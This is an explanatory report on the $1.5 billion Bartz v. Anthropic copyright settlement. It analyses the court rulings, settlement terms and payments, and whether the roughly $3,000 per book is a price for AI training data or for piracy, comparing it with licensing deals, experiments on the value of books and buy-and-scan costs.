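# The $1.5 billion Bartz v. Anthropic settlement as a price for training data

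## What the court decided and what the settlement pays

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, filed *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright class action, in the federal trial court in San Francisco in August 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had downloaded millions of books from online collections of pirated books. In the late summer of 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the rightsholders of 482,460 works, meaning the authors, publishers and estates that own the right to copy a work or earn royalties from it. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and payments began in the week of 23 November.

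The settlement pays roughly $3,000 per book, before lawyers' fees, to be shared among each book's rightsholders. People now often use this figure as an estimate of what a book is worth to an AI company. Whether it is a good estimate depends on whether Anthropic was paying for training data, paying for piracy, or settling a much larger liability at a discount. Deciding among these requires knowing which acts the court had held lawful and which claims the rightsholders gave up.

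### The fair-use order

These facts come mostly from the *Order on Fair Use*, which Judge William Alsup issued on 23 June 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In early 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about training licences, which permit the use of a work to train AI models for a fee, but then let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Engineers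 picked subsets of the pirated and scanned books to train various models.

Anthropic argued that all of this copying served one use, training. Alsup identified three uses: copying books to train models, scanning books the company had bought, and keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. He then considered whether each was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. The rule has four factors, which he assessed as follows.

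| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Library of pirated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | for fair use | for fair use | against |
| Nature of the copyrighted work | against | against | against |
| Amount copied | for fair use | for fair use | against |
| Effect on the market for the work | for fair use | neutral | against |
| Result | fair use | fair use | not fair use |

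Alsup ruled that training was fair use because he thought it highly transformative. The models map statistical relations between fragments of text to produce new text. He assumed in the writers' favour that the models had memorised their books almost word for word, but this did not help them because they did not allege that any infringing copy had ever reached a user of Claude. He ruled that the scanning was also fair use, but on a narrower ground. Anthropic owned each paper copy, destroyed it, and replaced it with one digital file that it did not share, so the number of copies did not rise.

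Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic kept the files indefinitely, including those it had decided never to train on, and in his view each download displaced a sale. He doubted that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it was for sale, even for an immediate fair use, but he did not base his decision on that doubt.

The order's analysis of the fourth fair use factor, market harm, bears most directly on price. The writers argued that unlicensed training was destroying an emerging market in training licences. Anthropic replied that the cost of so many negotiations would exceed the benefit, and that no such market would form. Alsup found that the evidence could support either account and, because Anthropic was the party asking for judgment, assumed that a market could develop. This did not change the result, because he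 held that lost fees count as market harm only where the law reserves the use to the owner. Earlier courts had counted lost fees when, for example, Texaco photocopied journal articles for its researchers, but those publishers were already licensing a right they owned. A market in training, he wrote, "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

One can object that this reasoning is circular, because it uses the fairness of the use to decide whether the market counts, when the market factor is supposed to help decide whether the use is fair. The reasoning holds up only if the finding that training is transformative can stand on its own. Still, when the parties negotiated, the law of the case was that Anthropic owed the three writers nothing for training as such. What Anthropic owed everyone else is less clear. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026), a guide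 for members of the US writers' association, points out that the training ruling bound only the named plaintiffs, because the class that Alsup later certified covered only piracy.

The order left the claims over the pirated library for a jury trial, set for 1 December 2025. Alsup added that if Anthropic later bought a book it had pirated, that would not excuse the piracy, though it might affect the damages.

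### The class and the size of the risk

The case became a threat to a company of Anthropic's size on 17 July 2025, when the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) allowed three plaintiffs with a handful of books between them to represent other owners. The plaintiffs had asked to represent owners of the pirated books and, separately, owners of the scanned ones. Alsup certified a class only for the books from LibGen and PiLiMi, whose catalogues listed titles, authors and publishers. He refused a class for the scanned books because the June order had removed most of the basis for their claim. He also refused one for Books3, because its files carried little more than rough filenames (one was just "math") and nobody had shown a quick way to identify the works.

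A book counted only if it had an ISBN, the standard book number, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. Its owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and also either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The five-year limit applied because courts presume that the facts on certificates for registrations made within that time are true. The other limit matters more for the money because only owners who meet it are entitled to statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that a court may award for each infringed work without proof of loss. Alsup also allowed only one recovery per work, however many copies Anthropic had taken. Together, these rules reduced some seven million files to 482,460 works.

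Statutory damages ordinarily run from $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum drops to $200 if the infringer reasonably believed that the copying was fair use. For the 482,460 works that the parties eventually listed, the total would have been about $96 million at $200 each, $362 million at $750, $14.5 billion at $30,000 and $72.4 billion at $150,000. In July, before that list existed, Anthropic's lawyers multiplied $150,000 by five million books to get $750 billion. They argued that liability on that scale would be ruinous and that Alsup should therefore refuse to certify the class. Alsup answered that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above him, did not let him consider the size of a defendant's liability when deciding on certification. ArentFox Schiff's *Judge Pauses Anthropic’s $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement*, a law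 firm's note, also refers to hundreds of billions of dollars. That figure is consistent with five million books but several times too high for the final class.

Damages at the top of the scale were possible but not guaranteed. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Alsup called the case on downloading strong but not certain to succeed. To win the larger sums, the plaintiffs would have had to prove wilfulness to a jury, and Alsup could have cut an award that grossly exceeded the evidence. He also cited a study of copyright cases in which the most common award was $750. In the plaintiffs' favour, the record already showed that Mann knew the libraries were pirated, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

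For a young company, the worst outcomes in that range mattered most. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reported that a loss at trial could have driven Anthropic into bankruptcy, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, on the publisher's legal blog, called the case "bet-the-company" litigation. Anthropic had petitioned the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification. The petition was fully briefed but undecided when the two sides signed a term sheet on 25 August 2025, 39 days after the court certified the class.

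### The terms

According to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, plus $3,000 for every work above 500,000. The final count was lower than estimated, but the minimum did not change, so the average rose to about $3,100 per work.

The count comes from the Works List, a closed list of the registered books that the settlement covers. Alsup insisted on closing it so that nobody could later dispute which claims had ended. An owner whose book is missing from the list gets nothing from the settlement but keeps every claim, even if the book meets all the other tests. Some books are missing only because a publisher failed to register them. The Authors Guild reports that Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for awards lost this way.

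The settlement pays the same amount for every listed work, regardless of its length, its sales, or whether Anthropic ever trained on it. Alsup's reason was that Anthropic had pirated all the works alike. How each payment is divided depends on contracts. The default for trade and university-press books is half to the author and half to the publisher, while educational books have no default split. An author who is the sole rightsholder receives the full amount.

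In return, Anthropic received a release, the set of legal claims that class members give up. The release covers past piracy and past copying of the listed works, including copying for training. It excludes claims about what the models produce and about conduct on or after 25 August 2025. Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors, noted in *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) that the release is broader than the piracy claim that was going to trial. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, told authors in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the deal gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

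Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi and all copies derived from them, except any it must preserve by law. It does not have to destroy or retrain any model. In the agreement, Anthropic represents that no part of either collection was in the training data of any Claude model it released commercially. This is consistent with Alsup's finding in the June order that Anthropic had trained models on parts of both collections, because those models may not have been released commercially. Anthropic therefore paid the $1.5 billion while denying that it had used the books in question to train its commercial models.

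### Claims, fees and payments

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, reported in the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 works, or 91.3 percent, by 16 April 2026. The 350 valid opt-outs, from class members who left the settlement and kept the right to sue separately, covered 1,802 works. She also allowed two late opt-outs, from an aunt and nephew who had written a book together and learned of the case within a few days of the deadline. The court received 54 objections or comments, many arguing that the sum was too small, and she overruled the objections.

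None of the money goes back to Anthropic. Rightsholders who filed claims also receive the shares for unclaimed works. The owners of unclaimed works still lose their legal claims against Anthropic unless they opted out. This applies to roughly 40,000 works.

The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million, a fifth of the fund, then reduced their request to $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín considered even the lower sum a windfall because it was nearly seven times the value of the lawyers' hours at their usual rates. She awarded 3.75 times that value, or $101,561,111. She also granted $2,635,197 for past expenses, a reserve of $18.22 million for future costs and $15,000 to each of the three class representatives.

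Anthropic was to fund the settlement in four instalments: $300 million by 2 October 2025, $300 million within a week of final approval, $450 million by 25 September 2026 and $450 million by 25 September 2027. The lawyers expected to hold $1.083 billion, including interest, by autumn 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI copyright suits. The first payment from this money was $2,203.56 per work, about 70 percent of the total. It went first to works whose claimants agreed on how to divide it.

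Anthropic's stock listing in mid-November brought the last instalment forward to mid-December 2026, because the settlement requires payment within 30 days of a listing. Anthropic had not yet deposited the money when the Authors Guild updated its guide on 23 November. The blog estimates that the balance will add about $930 per work.

After final approval, objectors could appeal. The Guild's guide lists two reasons a rightsholder might still be waiting for money: a dispute between claimants and the outstanding deposit. It doesn't mention an appeal, which suggests that none was holding up the first payments but does not rule one out.

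### The per-work figure by denominator

People who quote "$3,000 a book" often calculate it in different ways. Fees, expenses, the cost reserve and the representatives' awards total $122.5 million, leaving $1.3775 billion for rightsholders before interest.

| Amount | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 482,460 listed works | $3,109 |
| $1.5 billion | 440,490 claimed works | $3,405 |
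| $1.3775 billion, after fees and costs | 440,490 claimed works | $3,127 |
| $3,127 | an author and a publisher in equal shares | about $1,560 |
| $1.5 billion | seven million downloaded files | about $214 |

The first and third results are close only by coincidence. The unclaimed works added slightly more to each share than the lawyers and administrators took out. The third result could still change slightly as interest accrues and the court decides how much of the reserve to spend. It closely matches the payments, since $2,203.56 plus the blog's $930 is about $3,134.

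The first result is the natural one to compare with what an AI company might pay for a book by other means, because Anthropic's payment bought a release for listed works whether or not anyone claimed them. For an author comparing the settlement with a licensing company's offer, the $1,560 is the better starting point. The $214 is what the settlement cost Anthropic for each file it took from the two libraries. No rightsholder receives that amount, and the seven million files include duplicates and books outside the class. The figure will hold only if the owners of the unlisted books, who released no claims, never collect.

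## The case that $3,000 is a price for books as training data

Soon after Anthropic settled, people who sell or study training data began to treat the $3,000 per work as a going rate. The Authors Guild said, in a statement reposted by the blogger Taylor, that "AI companies must pay for the books they use" as they pay for the other components of their models. Ropes & Gray expects the settlement to serve as a benchmark in other copyright suits and thinks it may speed up licensing. Zachary Haynes, a former licensing director at Oxford University Press, suggests in *AI Licensing* (2025), his pricing guide for academic and non-profit publishers, that the figure could raise the prices publishers can charge. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) includes the settlement in a table of 24 data deals, but labels it a legal settlement over unauthorised use. *Representative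 Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (Lou, 2026) goes furthest, arguing that the settlement "establishes a benchmark price" and so refutes the claim that no market in training licences can work.

The best evidence for this reading is the release, which covers past training as well as piracy. The training claims had some value because Alsup's ruling on training bound only the three named writers, so the other owners could have sued over training and hoped for a different judge. Part of what Anthropic paid was to remove that risk, and that part was a payment for training. It may be a small part, because if Anthropic is right that none of its commercial models trained on the pirated files, the training it paid for produced nothing that it sold.

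Supporters can also point out that the parties reached terms at arm's length with the help of a neutral mediator, as the Authors Guild notes, after each side had seen much of the other's evidence. Rightsholders who disliked the price could opt out, and the owners of only 1,802 works did. The bargain resembles the usual test of market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, but it differs from a licence negotiation in what happens if talks fail. A publisher that refuses a licence offer keeps its book and its rights, and the would-be buyer goes without. Anthropic already had the books, and the two sides would have faced a jury. The small number of opt-outs means that few owners wanted to sue for more, but the rest would not necessarily have sold a training licence for $3,000.

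### Macmillan's offer

Macmillan has already used the $3,000 figure once outside the settlement, to set its offer to authors whose books it had failed to register. *Authors Have Questions* (Cader, 2025) reported the offer soon after the settlement. Macmillan said that "this was largely our mistake and we take full responsibility" (quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). It promised each affected author whatever the settlement would have paid that author, which is about half the per-work figure under the default split.

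The offer is hard to carry out because, as Writer Beware points out, Macmillan must work out which unregistered books Anthropic downloaded, and only one of the two collections, LibGen, is publicly available. Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, knew of no other publisher that had agreed to pay. That September, the Authors Guild (2026) called on publishers to pay for the works they had failed to register.

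Macmillan's promise shows that the figure can settle a dispute to which Anthropic is not a party. But it is weak evidence about the price of data, because Macmillan gets no data and no right to license any. Macmillan is replacing a payment that its authors lost through its error, and it would owe them the same sum whatever Anthropic had been paying for.

### What licences pay per title

The third argument for the benchmark is that $3,000 is close to what AI companies pay for licences. When Publishers Weekly reported the settlement, it compared the figure with an offer that HarperCollins had sent to authors in November 2024. An unnamed technology company, widely believed to be Microsoft, wanted to train on selected nonfiction from the publisher's backlist. According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, the company would pay $5,000 per title, split equally between author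 and publisher, so the $2,500 in many reports is the author's half. The licence would last up to three years (Fortune, 2024).

The buyer also agreed to limit its system's output to 200 consecutive words or 5 percent of a book's text, and pledged not to scrape pirate sites. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told Publishers Weekly (2024) that HarperCollins regarded the deal as a one-off that set no precedent. Yet people cite this licence as a benchmark more often than any other.

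Other disclosed prices are mostly lower. Haynes collected prices from unnamed academic deals that gave AI developers perpetual rights to train on books but not to display them. The high, medium and low prices were $3,000, $1,500 and $100 for bestsellers, $2,500, $1,250 and $350 for textbooks, and $1,500, $550 and $100 for monographs. Elsewhere in the guide, Haynes puts the top of the range at $2,000, so the $3,000 may be an outlier. Arcadia Publishing, which specialises in local history, paid most authors $340 a book, according to The Romance Studio's *Arcadia Publishing Strikes Controversial AI Deal, Offers Authors Payment and Opt-Out Option*. Johns Hopkins University Press offered its authors a little under $100 per work for a catalogue of 3,000 titles, according to a Slate article quoted in Legally Sociable's *Local histories online and thrown into the AI training process*.

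These last two sums are authors' shares, and neither publisher disclosed its total. Hershberger (2025) reported in *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing* that Bloomsbury, which had not yet finalised a deal, proposed to give authors 20 percent of any licence for its academic and professional backlist. If Hopkins used a similar share, a rough guess is that the buyer paid about $500 per title, close to the middle price for monographs in Haynes's guide.

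For another comparison, Google agreed in 2008 to settle an older class action with authors and publishers over its scanning of library books. It would have paid at least $60 for each book it had already scanned, plus 63 percent of its revenue from selling access to the scans. The agreement would also have let Google use the scans in ways that displayed no text to the public, including internal research and development, which comes close to describing language model training. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in 2011, partly because it would have used a class action over past scanning to give Google rights to exploit whole books in the future.

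| Deal | Price per title | What the payer gets | Period | Future use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* settlement | $3,109 in total, before fees | release of claims over past piracy and training | before 25 August 2025 | no |
| HarperCollins | $5,000 in total, $2,500 to the author | training, with limits on output | up to three years | yes |
| Academic deals: bestsellers | $100 to $3,000 in total | training without display | perpetual | yes |
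| Academic deals: textbooks | $350 to $2,500 in total | training without display | perpetual | yes |
| Academic deals: monographs | $100 to $1,500 in total | training without display | perpetual | yes |
| Arcadia | $340 to most authors | training | undisclosed | yes |
| Johns Hopkins | just under $100 to the author | training | undisclosed | yes |
| Google Books (rejected) | at least $60, plus a share of revenue | release for past scanning, right to sell access, internal research | past scanning and later use | yes |

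Licence prices range from $100 to $5,000. The settlement falls within that range, as its supporters argue, but so would almost any plausible sum. Only the HarperCollins offer is higher than the settlement. The $3,109 is above the highest price in every one of Haynes's categories, even though those buyers received perpetual rights and Anthropic received none. If the settlement were simply a price for data, Anthropic would have paid more than the going rate and received much less than other buyers did.

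The Google comparison supports the same conclusion. Google would have paid $60 per book up front, about a fiftieth as much, in return for a release and a long list of future rights. The gap is narrower than that because $60 in 2008 was worth perhaps $90 in 2025 and Google would also have owed a share of revenue. Even so, US law set the same range of statutory damages per work in both cases. One large difference is that Google had scanned borrowed library books and had a serious fair use defence, whereas Anthropic had already lost that defence for its pirated library.

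Some of the best-known data deals cannot go in the table because they have no clear price per work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to use its news, recipes and sports coverage for training and for summaries by its Alexa assistant. There is no right number of articles to divide that fee by. It covers new articles every day, and if it also covers older ones, the count could include an archive that goes back to 1851. Part of the fee is also for showing current news to Alexa's users, which is not training. Academic publishers' totals are similarly hard to convert into a price per work. Writeo puts Wiley's AI licensing revenue at $49 million for the year to April 2026, but that sum combines journals, textbooks and reference works and comes from 19 customers, only four of which were licensing content to train language models.

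### Problems with the benchmark

Several people who welcome the settlement as a sign of a market concede that it did not pay for permission to train on books. Dan Conway, head of the UK's Publishers Association, hoped that it would push technology companies to license works. In the same statement, published by the International Publishers Association, he called the outcome "fundamentally limited" because it covered only past use of pirated books. A representative of the German licensing firm Bookwire told Publishers Weekly that the $3,000 was evidence that AI companies will pay for content, but added that it compensated rightsholders for illegal use of the datasets, not for training. Ropes & Gray concedes that developers who have not pirated books may be able to negotiate from reasonable market royalties instead of statutory damages, in which case the settlement would not be a benchmark for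 them.

Paying for past use and paying for future use can have similar results. The Australian Society of Authors asked what would happen when the HarperCollins term ended. If the buyer only has to stop training later models on a book, it can keep using the model it has already trained. A three-year licence would then leave the buyer in much the same position as a release for past training. To train a new model on the book, however, a licensee can reuse the same files during its term, while Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and find a lawful copy.

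The settlement does not distinguish between books either. One objector told the court that books with a "more important function" deserved more than fiction and humour, and Haynes's figures show that licensing buyers pay very different sums for different kinds of book. Models also memorise some books much more than others. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of 200 books could be recovered from 14 models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 32 percent of *Things Fall Apart* but under 1 percent of *The Water Dancer*. Memorisation is a poor measure of value, since a model may memorise a famous book mainly because passages from it recur across the web. A flat rate does not by itself disqualify the settlement as a benchmark, because HarperCollins also offered one price for every title. But in the HarperCollins deal the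 buyer had selected the books, whereas Anthropic took whatever the pirate libraries held, and registration records then determined which books it paid for.

Licence fees partly reflect legal risk, so they are not independent evidence of what data is worth. A company that buys a licence gets both the text and protection from a lawsuit. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that copying a book without permission will lead to a $30,000 award, it should be willing to pay up to $3,000 for a licence even if the book adds nothing to its model. The settlement price also reflects the expected cost of losing in court. Licence fees and the settlement price could therefore be similar because both reflect the same legal risk, and their similarity would be weak evidence of what books are worth as data.

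Sellers have legal motives too. Rasenberger said in 2024 that the Guild's goal was to make AI use "part of a licensing regime rather than to be considered fair use". Lou develops this into a theory that a large settlement creates evidence of a licensing market, which helps later plaintiffs show that unlicensed training harms the market for their work. The theory may describe the parties' strategy correctly, but as an argument about price it is circular, because companies pay under threat of liability and their payments then help to establish that liability. Alsup would also have rejected the argument, because he held that copyright law did not reserve such a market to authors.

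The circularity is only partial. HarperCollins made its offer ten months before the settlement, so the settlement cannot have set that price, although lawsuits against AI companies were already under way. Buyers also pay more for clean digital files than for scans, which suggests that they care about the text itself. Haynes supplies a rough way to separate the price of the text from the price of permission. Buyers have paid as little as $3.25 each for out-of-copyright books that nobody had yet put online, and those books carry no copyright risk. They are also old, which may make them less useful, so permission cannot account for the whole gap between $3.25 and several hundred dollars. But age is unlikely to explain most of it.

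### What experiments show about the value of books

If legal risk distorts prices, another approach is to measure directly how much books help a model. The strongest result in the authors' favour concerns imitating a writer's style. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative-writing programmes, to compete with AI models at writing passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and 20 sample passages as the human writers. In the second, the researchers bought the e-books of 30 living authors and fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe each one's content, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the excerpt from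 the description.

The same 28 writers judged pairs of passages without knowing which were human, and never judged their own.

| Expert judges | With sample passages only | After fine-tuning on complete works |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | 82.7% preferred the human | 62.2% preferred the AI |
| Closeness to the author's style | 72.0% preferred the human | 81.1% preferred the AI |

Besides the difference in training, the first condition used three models and 50 authors, while the second used one model and 30 authors. Still, a reversal this large is strong evidence that training on an author's books can greatly improve a model's imitation of that author.

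A companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), put the cost of fine-tuning and generating enough output for a 100,000-word manuscript at $25 to $276 per author. The median was $81, about 0.3 percent of what the human writers would charge, which implies a human fee of roughly $27,000. The saving is far larger than $3,000, although it leaves out the labour of turning raw output into a publishable book. Readers' preference for the AI showed almost no correlation with how much text the researchers had used for each author. A developer who wants to imitate a novelist may therefore need some of that novelist's books but gain little from adding the last few.

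For general-purpose models, however, which are what Anthropic mainly sells, the evidence suggests that books are valuable in bulk. *Stacked from One* (2026) compared language models whose additional training included Books3, the pirated set that Anthropic had also downloaded, with models trained without it. The models without Books3 were worse at predicting text (they had higher perplexity). The paper's explanation, that professionally written books are better organised and less noisy than other data, is plausible but untested.

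A single book seems to add almost nothing to a model. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models, an expert for Meta found that adding one book changed the model's scores on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent, which Meta called no different from noise. Meta had an obvious interest in a low number, and standard benchmarks may miss what a novel or a specialised monograph adds. But the finding is compatible with the one about Books3. Because books overlap in what they contribute, a developer might not notice the loss of any one book but could still end up with a worse model if it lost them all. Haynes reports that buyers already argue in negotiations that the more books a model has ingested, the less useful another one is.

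This leaves no single value per book that $3,000 could match. An author negotiating alone can withhold little of value to a general-purpose model, while rightsholders acting together could withhold a great deal. The class action resembled a collective seller in that it brought together the owners of 482,460 works, but it could threaten Anthropic only with a damages award. It could not withhold the books, because Anthropic could still buy printed copies and scan them.

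## The case that $3,000 is the price of piracy and a purchased copy is the price of data

Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the simplest objection to treating the settlement as a price for data. He told Bloomberg Government that books cost about $20 on average and "they should've just bought them". On this view, about $20 of the $3,109 per work (before fees) is the price of the copy Anthropic didn't buy, and the rest is the cost of having taken it illegally. Anthropic's position is similar. Aparna Sridhar, its deputy general counsel, told The Washington Post that the company had settled over how it acquired some materials, not over whether it could use them to develop AI.

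The definition of the class supports this view. Suppose Anthropic bought and scanned one novel and downloaded another from LibGen. The two are equally useful as training data, but the settlement pays $3,109 for the second and nothing for the first. When Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement, she also compared the payment with damages for infringement, noting that $3,000 was four times the statutory minimum of $750.

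### What Anthropic trained on

The argument is stronger if the pirated files never contributed to a product. Anthropic's representation that it trained no commercially released Claude model on LibGen or PiLiMi would support that.

Anthropic did train on pirated books, according to Alsup's June 2025 order. For each book it chose from its library, the company made a working copy, removed clutter such as repeated page headers, converted the text into tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and trained on the result. Alsup also wrote that Anthropic later became wary, for legal reasons, of training on pirated books.

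The representation can still be true, because it covers only commercially released models. But it names only two collections, which leaves out Books3. It also covers files rather than titles, so a commercial Claude model could have learned from a scan of a book that Anthropic had also pirated. Because the case settled, no jury tested the representation.

The pirated books may still have been valuable to the business. Alsup found that training successive models had convinced Anthropic that books were the most cost-effective way to build a leading model. Some of the evidence for this may have come from training on pirated copies. If so, they helped the company decide to buy lawful ones.

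### How buy-and-scan works

Anthropic called its programme of buying and scanning books Project Panama. In a planning document that the court unsealed in January 2026, the company described an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" and added, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The programme expanded in early 2024. Within about a year, Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026).

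Anthropic first bought books in bulk from distributors and second-hand suppliers, as Le360's *Project Panama* recounts. A hydraulic machine then cut off the spines so the loose pages could run through a high-speed scanner. Each book became a PDF with machine-readable text, and Anthropic built its own catalogue of the PDFs. In a proposal quoted by Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know that they were destroying millions*, Anthropic asked scanning firms to process between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

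Two legal rules made this possible. Under the first-sale doctrine, the owner of a lawful copy may resell or destroy it without the copyright owner's permission, which is why second-hand bookshops are legal. The doctrine does not permit copying, so the scanning also needed Alsup's ruling that replacing a paper book with a single digital file was fair use.

The reported totals are too vague to give an exact cost per book. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million and "millions" means two million to nine million books, Anthropic paid about $2 to $45 a book. Desai's $20 falls in the middle, and second-hand copies bought in bulk may well have cost less. It is unclear whether the total includes scanning.

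Desai's remark is less fair to Anthropic as it was in 2021. Five million books at $20 each would have cost $100 million, and the company had just announced its first large funding round, of $124 million. Scanning seven million books would also have taken between 21 months and seven years at the rates in the 2024 proposal. Piracy gave a new company a library that it could not have afforded or scanned quickly. By 2024 Anthropic could afford to buy books on this scale, and it did so.

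### The cost per token

AI developers usually measure training data in tokens. If an average book has 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 English words, the settlement's $3,109 a book comes to about $31,000 per million tokens. A purchased copy at $20 comes to $200 per million, so the settlement price is about 155 times as high.

| Quantity | At the settlement rate, before fees | At $20 a copy |
|---|---|---|
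| One book | $3,109 | $20 |
| One million tokens | about $31,000 | $200 |
| The 482,460 listed works (48 billion tokens) | $1.5 billion | about $10 million |
| The seven million downloaded files (700 billion tokens) | about $22 billion | $140 million |
| A training set of 15 trillion tokens | about $466 billion | $3 billion |

The second column leaves out the costs of scanning and storage. Even if these doubled the total, Anthropic could have acquired every work on the list for about $20 million, or just over 1 percent of what it agreed to pay.

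The last row uses 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024, and shows why nobody should apply the settlement rate to a whole training set. At the assumed length, that would be 150 million books, but Google estimated in 2010 that only about 130 million different books existed. Most of a training set that large comes from web pages, whose owners have rarely registered them with the US Copyright Office and so could not usually claim statutory damages. The settlement also paid by the work, so the price per token depends on a book's length rather than the quality of its data. A book of 50,000 tokens earned about $62,000 per million tokens, and one of 200,000 tokens earned about $15,500 per million.

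The row for the seven million files is more useful, because Anthropic did download that many. The file count overstates the number of distinct books, but the row suggests that a very large library would cost a developer tens of billions of dollars at the settlement rate, compared with perhaps a few hundred million for bought and scanned copies.

### What the two prices mean for a data budget

Anthropic's finances show how much either price would matter to a leading developer. When it settled in September 2025, the company had annualized revenue of $5 billion and was still losing money, Bloomberg Government reported. The settlement equaled more than three months of that revenue. Tod Cohen, a partner at the law firm Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, still called it a partial victory for Anthropic, because it came to less than 1 percent of the company's $183 billion valuation and Anthropic did not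 have to "break the models".

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. By then the settlement was a minor expense. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

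| | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Money on hand | $131 billion | 1.1% |
| Compute commitments | about $800 billion | 0.2% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | 8.9%, or about eight days' revenue |

Anthropic had already paid most of the settlement when it filed. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing a status report by the class's lawyers, dates the first of the two $450 million instalments to 19 August 2026, so only the second remained.

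The compute commitments are a much larger financial risk. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if its customers leave, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that this could put heavy pressure on its margins. Buying one copy of every listed book would cost $10 million, which is negligible next to $800 billion of computing. Anthropic could even pay the settlement rate again for the same 482,460 works without changing its plans much. Paying that rate for seven million books, however, would take about a sixth of its money on hand, and a smaller developer could not pay it at all.

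These comparisons concern what a developer can afford rather than what books are worth to it. A company with $131 billion will still pay $20 for a book if the law lets it. The difference between $10 million and $1.5 billion therefore depends heavily on whether training remains fair use. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors in the filing that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how some copyright doctrines apply to training. Anthropic also states a good-faith belief in fair use. That statement may help if the company loses a later case, because a defendant who sincerely and reasonably thought its copying was lawful is harder to portray as a wilful infringer.

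Even a small legal risk changes the arithmetic. The expected cost of training on a registered book that the developer has bought is

expected cost = price of the copy + (chance that training is infringement × award per work).

If a developer has a 5 percent chance of losing in court and the award would be the $750 minimum, the expected cost of a $20 book is $57.50. Almost two thirds of that is legal risk, and the share rises with the award. A developer that counts only the $20 assumes it has no chance of losing.

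### Market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's fair use order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court gave a reason to doubt that assumption when he ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the suit over its Llama models. He agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative and that authors could not count lost fees for training licences as market harm, because that argument would be circular. But he thought training would often be illegal anyway, on a theory known as market dilution.

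The theory concerns the fourth fair use factor, market harm. Courts usually ask whether the new product substitutes for the original work, as a pirated copy would. Chhabria argued that a language model can harm the market for a book without reproducing any of it. Someone who trains a model on many romance novels can use it to produce enormous numbers of new ones at almost no cost. Together, the new novels compete for the same readers, reduce sales and weaken the incentive to write. He expected the effect to vary by genre and author. A famous novelist might lose little, while a new writer of genre fiction might never find an audience.

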